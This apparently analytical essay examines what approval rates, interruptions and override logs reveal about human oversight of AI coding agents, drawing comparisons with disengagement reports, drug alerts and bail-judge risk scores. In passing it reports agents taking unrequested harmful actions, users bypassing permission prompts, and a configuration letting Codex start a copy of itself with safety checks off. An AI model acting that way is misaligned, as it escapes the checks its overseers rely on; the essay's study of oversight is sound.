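| Anthropic, coding sessions | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 91.7% | 73% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% | 73% |

The approval rates in the last column follow from the published counts and percentages. The two smaller experiments have the same approval rate, although their catch rates differ by almost 15 percentage points.

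The difference in tasks explains part of the gap between the two smaller studies and Anthropic's 13.6%. Participants in the smaller studies only had to review, and they saw a bad item every two or three decisions. Anthropic's testers were coding when the prompts interrupted them, and they saw one planted command per session. In this respect, Anthropic's experiment is closer to how developers use an agent.

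The meaning of "bad" also differs between the studies. In Yan's study, 88% of the participants who reviewed every action let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Allowing a useful call is hardly a lapse of attention. Approving a clearly dangerous command is harder to excuse, so Anthropic's result remains good evidence that people who answer prompts in the middle of other work can miss most of the dangerous ones. It is weaker evidence that 13.6% is the right number for developers in general.

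### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at outcomes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. An AI model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Anthropic found harm of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level it tested.

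The main difficulty is that users choose the mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, and some users do something similar. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product blog, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most things but leaves it and verifies each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure.

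If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the work in which a mistake can damage a production system. Suppose that serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that touch production and in 1% of the others, in either mode. If 59% of the flagged manual sessions and 16% of the flagged auto mode sessions touch production, the harm rates would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the mode made no difference. These proportions are invented, but Anthropic reports no adjustment for type of work that would rule out this explanation.

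The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates. If the safety pipeline flagged 2% of manual sessions and 6% of auto mode sessions, for example, serious unrequested harm would occur in about 13 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 14 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions.

The comparison per session may also be biased in the opposite direction, against auto mode. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. If auto mode sessions contain more actions, they have more opportunities for harm, and a comparison per action would favour auto mode more strongly. Randomly assigning the modes to similar work would deal with most of these problems.

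### Actions that never produce a prompt

An approval rate covers only actions that trigger a permission prompt. Users can avoid prompts by creating an allow-rule, which approves in advance every command that fits a pattern, or by turning on a mode that bypasses all prompts.

Allow-rules and bypassed permissions are both common. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands. It says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so Anthropic considers such a rule practically the same as allowing everything. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five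 weeks. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file gave Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with the safety checks turned off.

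Bypass mode, like the saved approval for tests in the earlier example, can lower the approval rate without any added scrutiny, especially if the least careful users turn it on. Suppose ten developers each answer 100 prompts. Eight approve everything and two reject 10 prompts each, so the approval rate is 98%. If four of the eight then turn on bypass mode, the rate falls to 96.7%, but 400 actions go ahead without review.

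Allow-rules also complicate the comparison of real sessions. They apply in Manual mode, so some of the harm in the "manually approved" sessions may have come from commands that no one saw. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules and sends the commands they would have allowed to the classifier.

The approval rate also depends on which actions the product sends for approval. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, published by the company, Codex took 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which denied 7. The approval rate is therefore 99.0% if only reviewed actions are counted, and 99.93% if all actions are counted.

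Auto mode will make future approval rates for Claude Code hard to compare with the 97%. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The prompts that follow will come from sessions with repeated blocks, so a larger share of them may deserve a refusal. If users approve 85% of these prompts, the lower rate won't be evidence that users have become more careful.

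Like people's approval rates, the classifier's denial rate doesn't show whether its decisions were right. Gusto found that about 10% of its session transcripts included at least one denial by auto mode, and Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But the figure would be the same if the classifier had blocked only harmless commands in those sessions.

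### Acceptance of code suggestions

The acceptance rate for code suggestions is an older measure that was never meant to show whether developers catch errors. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) compared usage measurements from GitHub Copilot with how productive developers said they were. The researchers were surprised to find that acceptance correlated better with reported productivity than did measures of how much of the suggested code persisted.

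If the rate drops, GitHub tells managers to suspect configuration problems or less relevant suggestions. The rate would also drop if a team started reading suggestions more critically, but a manager following the dashboard guidance would then check software versions.

A high acceptance rate is not reliable evidence of quality, as recent data on coding agents show. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code that agents produced survived into users' commits. The share was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% where people and agents both contributed. The researchers say that the higher share could reflect better-targeted code or less scrutiny. Although users kept more of the agent's code in vibe coding sessions, an automated security scanner found more new vulnerabilities in those commits, 0.47 per 1,000 lines compared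 with 0.15 in the jointly written ones. The two kinds of session may involve different projects, so this doesn't prove that less scrutiny caused the difference.

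## What do interruptions show?

A user who has turned off permission prompts can still stop the agent while it is working. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic treats such interruptions as evidence that experienced users keep supervising Claude Code after they stop approving each action. Interrupting takes more initiative than clicking "yes", so it is a more plausible sign of attention. But people also stop agents for reasons unrelated to errors, and a count of interruptions leaves out the times when someone should have stopped the agent and didn't.

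### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic used data from whole Claude Code sessions and could follow users from one session to the next. It also sampled 998,481 individual actions from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products, but it could not link those actions into sessions.

The interruption figures come from Claude Code and are measured per turn. A turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise over that range, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9%.

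The most experienced users in these data are unusual. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the study on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, weekends included.

For the API, Anthropic had Claude judge from the context of each action whether a person was involved. Claude found some human involvement in 73% of actions, and at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, in 80%. Human involvement was lower on high-complexity tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). When Claude found no human involvement, it was nearly always right. But the figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes counted people who weren't steering the agent, such as the writer of a message that the agent was moderating.

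The 73% figure could also understate human review. Anthropic acknowledges that a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see. The figure is therefore a ceiling only on the involvement visible from the API.

### Why people stop the agent

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the largest group, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In 7% the user had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed the requirements. The published list does not cover the remaining third.

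The 32% of interruptions in which users correct or inform Claude are the only ones that could clearly include caught errors, but they also include cases where the user had forgotten to mention a fact. If that share is the same at every level of experience, new users interrupt for these reasons in about 1.6% of turns and experienced users in about 2.9%. If the share is 32% among new users but only 18% among experienced ones, the rate is about 1.6% for both, and experienced users' additional interruptions all come from impatience, changed plans and other reasons.

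Users mostly correct the agent after it has finished its turn. In a collection of real coding sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% their next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. An interruption can't undo a command that has already run. The median turn lasts under a minute, so a user who relies on interrupting has little time to prevent a deletion.

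### When the agent stops itself

Claude Code can also pause to ask a question, and Anthropic considers these pauses an important kind of oversight. The most common reason, at 35% of pauses, is to offer a choice between approaches. Another 13% are to clarify a vague request, and 11% are to get approval before acting. Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude stops to ask more than twice as often as people interrupt it.

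Baumann and colleagues found the opposite order. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The developers they studied work on public projects and chose to publish their session logs, and most of the sessions are more recent than Anthropic's, so both studies may be right about their own users.

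A pause can prevent an error by letting a person decide. But the agent pauses only when it suspects that something is unclear, so an agent confident that it should delete the shared branches will not ask. Anthropic cautions that Claude may pause at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, so the number of pauses has the same weakness as the number of interruptions.

### The argument for active monitoring

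Anthropic's reasoning about experienced users has five steps:

1. As people gain experience, they let Claude work without approval in more of their sessions.
2. They also interrupt it in more of their turns.
3. New users rarely need to interrupt, because they approve each action before it happens.
4. To interrupt usefully, a person has to be following what the agent does.
5. Experienced users have therefore not given up oversight, but have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in.

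The two measurements are clear enough, but how large they are is open to interpretation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* uses the same figures to emphasize the opposite point, that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The argument is weaker where it connects the two measurements, because both are averages over all experienced users and don't show that people interrupt the sessions running on auto-approve. Suppose that 40% of sessions use auto-approve, that all sessions have the same number of turns, and that nobody interrupts an auto-approved one. An interruption rate of 15% in the other sessions would then produce the overall 9%. All the interruptions could therefore come from people who still approve actions, with no visible monitoring by the rest. Anthropic could check this by comparing interruption rates with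 and without auto-approve among equally experienced users.

An interruption also may not mean that the developer was following the work. A developer who comes back from lunch, finds Claude hanging and stops it had not been monitoring it. Effort doesn't guarantee understanding either. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who found monitoring and interruptions more taxing tended to agree more strongly that they approved code without fully understanding it.

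### Other explanations for the rise

Anthropic names harder tasks, which would need more human input, as a possible cause of the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9%. But its later *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that users interrupt only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude itself pauses about twice as often. Task complexity is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise.

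Long-standing users may also interrupt more turns because their turns are longer, which gives them more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a prompt sets off about 5 actions in a typical novice session and 12 in an expert one. If new and long-standing users differed in the same way, interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even as the rate per turn nearly doubled. However, expertise in that study means command of the task at hand, not time spent with Claude Code. Complex tasks presumably involve longer turns too, so the small effect of complexity also weakens this explanation.

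Anthropic also mentions the default settings, which at the time required beginners to approve each action. A beginner who dislikes a command can answer "no" at the prompt, whereas a user on auto-approve has to interrupt to get the same result. Suppose that in 100 turns a beginner refuses a prompt in 6 and interrupts in 5, while a veteran refuses in 2 and interrupts in 9. Both have stepped in 11 times. Anthropic's account of a change in strategy allows for this substitution, but if substitution explains the rise in interruptions, the rise is not a sign of greater vigilance. The added interruptions may not even make up for the refusals that stopped when users turned the prompts off.

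Some of the rise could come from people leaving, a composition effect that also distorts average rejection rates. If half of all newcomers interrupt in 1% of turns and half in 9%, the average is 5%. If the first half then stop using the product, the average rises to 9%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Anthropic's study of expertise makes this plausible, since novices abandoned 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, while other users abandoned 5% to 7%. But people who abandon a session may keep using Claude Code, and frustrated users may be frequent interrupters, in which case their departure would hide part of a real increase. Following the same people from their first sessions onwards would show how much of the rise comes from people leaving.

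Data from outside Anthropic give its interpretation little support. Baumann and colleagues found that the interruption rate stayed stable while "vibe coding" grew from under 20% of sessions to over 50%. The rate was also similar across ways of working, although vibe-coded commits introduced more vulnerabilities per line. Users who delegated nearly all the coding evidently did not interrupt more to make up for it. This is only indirect evidence about experience, since the researchers compared ways of working rather than new and long-standing users.

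### A fall that is also good news

In the same study, Anthropic reports that its own employees' average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December. Anthropic presents this decline as favourable, with users granting Claude more autonomy and getting better results while needing to step in less.

It has some evidence for this. Claude's success rate on the employees' most challenging tasks doubled over the same months. If the agent had not improved and people had just stopped paying attention, failures would probably have increased. However, Claude judged both the difficulty of the tasks and whether they succeeded. A judge that reads the transcript can miss errors that nobody in the session noticed, and those errors matter most for oversight.

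Success rates can also vary considerably with how success is measured. Anthropic's study of expertise includes a stricter category, verified success, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests or a matching commit. Novice sessions achieved at least partial success 77% of the time but verified success only 15% of the time. Even the stricter measure doesn't show whether the code worked after the session ended.

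The two findings are compatible. Customers may interrupt more as they learn to supervise, and employees may intervene less because the model has improved. But if we interpret a rise in interruptions as active monitoring and a fall as a sign of a better agent, no change in either direction can be evidence of poor oversight.

### A prediction that could fail

To make the interruption rate informative, Anthropic would have to say in advance which pattern it expects and which would prove it wrong. It does expect the rate to level off as users settle into a stable style of oversight, but the rate would also level off under the rival explanations, for example once most of the dissatisfied users had left.

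A better prediction would concern the turns in which the agent goes wrong. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 turns contain something the user ought to stop. The interruption rates of 5% and 9% could then arise as follows:

| | Interruptions | Warranted | Unwarranted | Warranted but never made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | 50 | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| Experienced users who monitor better | 90 | 55 | 35 | 45 |
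| Experienced users who are less patient | 90 | 20 | 70 | 80 |

Better monitoring raises the catch rate from 20% to 55%, while impatience leaves it at 20% and more than doubles the unwarranted interruptions. Anthropic could therefore compare users' first 50 sessions with their sessions after the 500th, on comparable tasks with auto-approve on. It could predict that the share of faulty turns they stop will rise by at least 10 percentage points, while the share of sound turns they stop will change little. If the two shares rose together, or neither changed, the claim that users had become better at monitoring would fail.

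The same test works for a fall in interventions. If interventions fall only because the agent makes fewer errors, users should still stop about the same share of those errors, but that share should drop if users have stopped watching.

### California's disengagement reports

California has a long public record of a similar count for driverless cars. From 2014 until this year, it required companies testing them to report disengagements, most of which were occasions when a safety driver took over. Journalists and companies used the count to judge the car, so fewer disengagements looked better, whereas Anthropic uses interruptions to judge the user and takes more of them as a good sign. The count depends on both how often the system errs and how readily a person steps in, so it can be used to judge one only if the other stays the same.

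The definition of a disengagement left room for judgement. California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required companies to report the type of road, the cause, who initiated the disengagement and the miles driven each month. A company had to count a deactivation when the technology failed or when safety required the driver to take immediate control. Yet the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later described the rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits*, a blog post, distinguishes interventions that prevented a collision or violation from those in which the driver only feared one. An earlier post on the same site, *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, calls disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams reported different things.

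The drivers' temperament also mattered. The Detroit News quoted the analyst Sam Abuelsamid, who said that a low number of miles per disengagement may reflect an operator who is less willing to wait and see whether the car recovers. At the top of the rankings, a little extra caution could greatly change the result. The Robot Report gives Waymo's 2020 figures as just under 629,000 miles, with one disengagement every 29,945 miles, which works out at 21 disengagements in the year. Another 21 made as a precaution would have halved Waymo's miles per disengagement.

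A company's routes could change its miles per disengagement even if the car and driver stayed the same. Suppose a car averages one disengagement every 5,000 miles downtown and one every 50,000 miles in the suburbs. A company that splits its driving evenly between the two will report about 9,100 miles per disengagement, and one that does 90% of its driving in the suburbs will report about 26,300. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) says that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. The reports also left out private roads, simulations, testing in other states and all driving under deployment permits, which cover commercial service.

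Companies that scored well on the measure still attacked it openly. Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) quotes Waymo's statement that the measure "does not provide relevant insights" into the capabilities of its system. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's founder, called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Claims Journal reports that both companies exceeded 12,000 miles per disengagement in 2019, and they led the rankings in 2020. Waymo had also publicised its improvement from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement in an earlier year.

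California has now dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes the replacement, which the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026. Companies must report miles travelled, system failures, and immobilisations, in which a driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane until a person drives or retrieves it. For cars under testing permits, they must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

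Hard braking doesn't depend on anyone's decision to intervene, so a more nervous driver can't raise the count. Reporting under the rule on system failures depends more on the driver. During testing with a driver, a company reports a failure when the driver takes over in response to it, so a failure the driver overlooks can still go unrecorded.

### Warranted interruptions, and those that never came

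For coding agents, an auditor could start with a sample of interrupted turns and judge whether the agent was going wrong when the user stopped it. The auditor should see the record only up to that moment, because the user's complaint would reveal the answer. This separates corrections from impatience, but it misses errors that users let through. To find those, the auditor needs a second sample of uninterrupted turns.

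Suppose that users interrupt 90 of 1,000 turns, and 40 of those interruptions were warranted. An auditor then examines 100 of the 910 uninterrupted turns and finds 6 that the user should have stopped. That suggests users missed about 55 turns that they should have stopped and caught about 42% of all such turns. With only 6 cases, the true percentage could plausibly be from 26% to 66%, so a useful audit would need a much larger sample.

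Telemetry should also record timing, because a warranted interruption fails to prevent harm if it comes after the agent has already sent a harmful email. For agents that hand control to a person, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring whether the handover was triggered correctly, how long the person took to acknowledge it and to gain competent control, and what the agent did in the meantime.

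People often fail to interrupt an agent because they don't notice its error, even when they have the means to stop it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that browses the web. The participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve consequential actions. When they asked it to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. Another task was ordering a pizza, and one participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when the browser showed two.

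Auditors may overlook the same things. In a later study, the researchers tested a new display with 12 participants. It set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. An auditor who relies on the agent's account of its work could therefore judge a turn sound when the user should have interrupted it. Checking the files, the shopping cart or the database directly would avoid some of those mistakes.

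## What do override logs show?

An override is a person's decision that departs from what a system recommended. Hospitals, child-welfare agencies and courts logged overrides long before coding agents existed. Like coding-agent logs, their logs record that someone disagreed with the system, but not who was right. In a few cases, researchers found out who was right, and their results show that the override rate had revealed little.

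### Appropriate overrides

A low override rate can mean that the system is usually right or that people defer to it, and a high rate can mean that the system is often wrong or that people dismiss good advice. A falling rate is therefore an improvement only if the overrides that disappeared were mostly mistaken, but researchers sometimes present it as a success in itself. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that a new way of scoring an AI's confidence cut clinicians' override rate from 87.6% to 33.3%, and treats the drop as a substantial improvement.

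An override can be judged appropriate by either of two standards: whether it was right given what the person knew at the time, or whether it led to a better outcome than following the recommendation would have. These standards can conflict. A patient may react badly to a drug that a doctor had good reasons to prescribe despite a warning, or may take it without harm after a doctor dismissed the same warning unread.

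In experiments where the correct answers are known, researchers can count both appropriate and mistaken overrides. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) covers ten datasets in which people made a judgement and then saw an AI's. In 21% of cases the AI disagreed and was right, but people adopted its answer in only 34% of those. In another 13% the AI disagreed and was wrong, and people kept their own correct answer in 80% of those. That is about 24 overrides per 100 decisions, 10 appropriate and 14 mistaken. People mostly kept their first answer whether or not the AI was right.

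Senior staff's overrides may be correct more often than junior staff's, but they can still be wrong. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends breaking override rates down by seniority and specialty, since a specialist who overrides most alerts and a junior doctor who accepts most of them may have different problems. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, professors rejected the AI's answer in 34% of cases and junior residents in 20%. The professors' final diagnosis was correct in 11 of their 26 rejections, and the junior residents' was correct in 8 of 48.

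People who reject a wrong suggestion can still answer incorrectly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which an AI had low confidence. They rejected its suggestion 23% of the time when it was right and 39% of the time when it was wrong. But after rejecting a wrong suggestion, they reached the correct answer only 28.9% of the time.

### Overridden drug alerts

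Software for ordering drugs warns doctors about allergies, dangerous combinations and unsuitable doses. A doctor overrides an alert by keeping the order despite the warning. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises Nanji and colleagues' study of 157,483 such alerts. On average, 53% of overrides were appropriate, but the share ranged from 12% for alerts about kidney function to 92% for allergy alerts.

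*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of this kind. In most of them, pharmacists or physicians checked the overrides against guidelines and patients' records. The table compares Nanji and colleagues' results with those of another study in the review, set in intensive care. Its last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides judged inappropriate, assuming that the overrides checked were typical of all overrides.

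| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Outpatients, kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Intensive care, kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 12 |
| Intensive care, drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% | 2 |

Doctors treating outpatients overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they made about eleven times as many inappropriate overrides of the kidney alerts. In intensive care, doctors overrode nearly all kidney alerts, and most of those overrides were appropriate. About half of the overridden alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and the researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant. Alerts about older patients had by far the lowest override rate, but most of the overrides were inappropriate. The experts had only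 21 of these overrides to judge.

Five of the 23 studies also examined harm, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. In the intensive-care study, possible or definite injuries from the drug followed 16.5% of inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of appropriate ones. Most of these injuries were possible rather than definite, and many were abnormal heart readings, but the difference still suggests that the experts had identified a real risk to patients. More than 80% of the inappropriate overrides led to no detected injury, so a hospital that judged each override only by its outcome would have missed most of the inappropriate ones.

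Expert judgements of whether an override was appropriate are uncertain too. Poly and colleagues also include a study of kidney alerts by Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), which covered outpatients in the same years as Nanji and colleagues' study. It found almost the same override rate, 78.2%, but classified 29.4% of the overrides as appropriate, compared with Nanji and colleagues' 12%. The two studies may have sampled different overrides or applied different criteria, but either way a hospital would get a very different impression of its doctors from each result.

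### Why careful clinicians override so much

If 93 of every 100 alerts are needless, a clinician who judges every alert correctly overrides 93% of them. An allergy alert may be needless because the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction. Other needless alerts result from faulty design. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that was meant for doctors admitting patients to hospital but fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened a patient's record.

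An alert can also be correct but impractical to act on. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes an AI tool that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. During testing, the tool produced too many of its most serious alerts because parts of a patient's history were missing. These alerts weren't unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have meant changing how clinicians documented visits too much, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold.

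*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that too many needless alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss the alerts that matter. A study of an emergency department in Seoul is consistent with this. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) reviewed the medical records behind 382 alerts of 20 kinds that doctors frequently overrode. They judged only 28 of the alerts relevant to the patient. The doctors responded appropriately to 92.4% of the 382 alerts but ignored 15 of the 28 relevant ones.

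If overriding an irrelevant alert is always appropriate, a doctor who overrode every alert unread would have responded appropriately 92.7% of the time, about as often as the real doctors did. If we count an irrelevant alert as the system's error, the real doctors had a catch rate of 96% and a false-alarm rate of 54%. The catch rate alone would make them look excellent. However, the reviewers had only fair agreement on which responses were appropriate (kappa 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

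The Seoul log also missed many overrides. It listed 182 of the 382 alerts as heeded, but in at least 155 of those cases the doctor ordered the same drug again within 48 hours. Park and colleagues counted these as overrides, which brought the override rate to 92.9%.

Logs can also include overrides that aren't disagreements. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those overrides, they explained that they would repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. Many of these clinicians may have followed the advice later.

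### A faulty score in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. When a child's predicted risk of being removed from home scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

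The county later discovered that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so parts of a family's history could be missing from the calculation. The displayed scores were usually close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used recalculated inputs to work out the score the same model should have produced for each call, so they could compare it with the score staff saw and the decision staff made.

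Staff departed from the displayed score more often when it was wrong, especially when it was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had underestimated and around 30% of the others. The two rates would have been equal if staff had followed the displayed score alone. Staff declined 34% of all investigations labelled mandatory, but 43% of those mislabelled as mandatory. The researchers found no such clear pattern for overestimated risks outside the highest scores.

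Staff changed their decisions when the tool arrived, which suggests they were not simply ignoring it. Had they ignored it, its mistakes could not have affected them. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified as mandatory. Afterward they investigated 71% of such calls, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%.

Later events also support the staff's judgement. After each investigation, a social worker decided whether to open a case and provide services. Among investigated calls in the same band of displayed scores, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated risk, compared with 15% of the others. There is no such outcome data for calls that staff declined to investigate.

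An ordinary log would have contained only the displayed score and the decision. If staff investigated a call with a score of 12, the log would not show whether they had noticed a missing history or overreacted to an alarming caller. The recalculated score distinguished between these possibilities on average, was available even for calls that nobody investigated, and did not depend on an expert's opinion of the decision.

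The recalculated score is still a prediction, so it shows what the tool should have displayed, not whether a child was in danger. Some scores also changed because the records changed as a case developed, for example when a different adult was identified as the perpetrator. Those recalculations may have used information that nobody had at the time of the call, though De-Arteaga and colleagues expect this had less effect than the false zeros.

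The staff could look up the original records and had learned to do the job before the tool existed, advantages that other reviewers may lack. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

Bail judges in many American courts see an algorithmic score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations overall. They overrode 12% of those to release a defendant and 54% of those to detain one.

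A judge may override the algorithm because they prefer to release more or fewer people, which says nothing about their skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm),

where M is the share of released defendants who miss court or are rearrested. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them go on to do so, a rate of 17.5%. If the rate would have been 15% among the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores, ΔM is 2.5 percentage points, and the judge's departures made the decisions worse.

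The selective labels problem arises here too, because the judge detained some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released. The researchers could get around it because the court assigned judges to cases roughly at random within each shift, so all judges faced similar defendants. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers extended those judges' results along a fitted line to a release rate of 100% to estimate how the whole group would have behaved if released.

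By this measure, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, they raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, though this figure has a standard error of 14 points. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm.

Skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so their override rates would not have distinguished them. They also used the information in the algorithm similarly, but seem to have differed in how they used other information. For example, after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the less skilled judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer people over the next four shifts, while the skilled judges showed no significant change. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on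 AI in courts, considers the evidence about what makes some judges better suggestive because it covers only 62 judges.

Judges can apply overrides unevenly as well as inaccurately. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research in Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, by contrast, judges' overrides spared young people some of the longer sentences that a risk tool would have produced. Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants with the same estimated potential for misconduct, and found that about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm. More accurate judges also tended to be more even-handed.

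These findings depend heavily on the random assignment. Without it, the researchers would have had to allow for anywhere from none to all of the detained defendants misbehaving if released, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Even with it, the estimates were too imprecise to grade most individual judges. The method also requires a clear objective. Bail judges in this city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct. But a sentencing judge can weigh several aims, so departing from an accurate risk score may be right.

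### What made the logs informative

Expert review of individual cases is the easiest of these methods to repeat elsewhere because it needs neither a software fault nor random assignment. As with interruptions, though, it has to include the cases where people agreed with the system. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking court cases with an AI's help and also used a comparison group who worked without it. It counted a case as over-reliance when assisted reviewers accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right. The assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes.

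A known fault can provide evidence about real work with little extra effort. If a coding tool had shown wrong risk labels on its permission prompts for a week, its maker could work out the correct labels and check whether users had refused the mislabelled commands more often. The maker could do this only if it had recorded what users saw, which Claude Code's exported events do not include.

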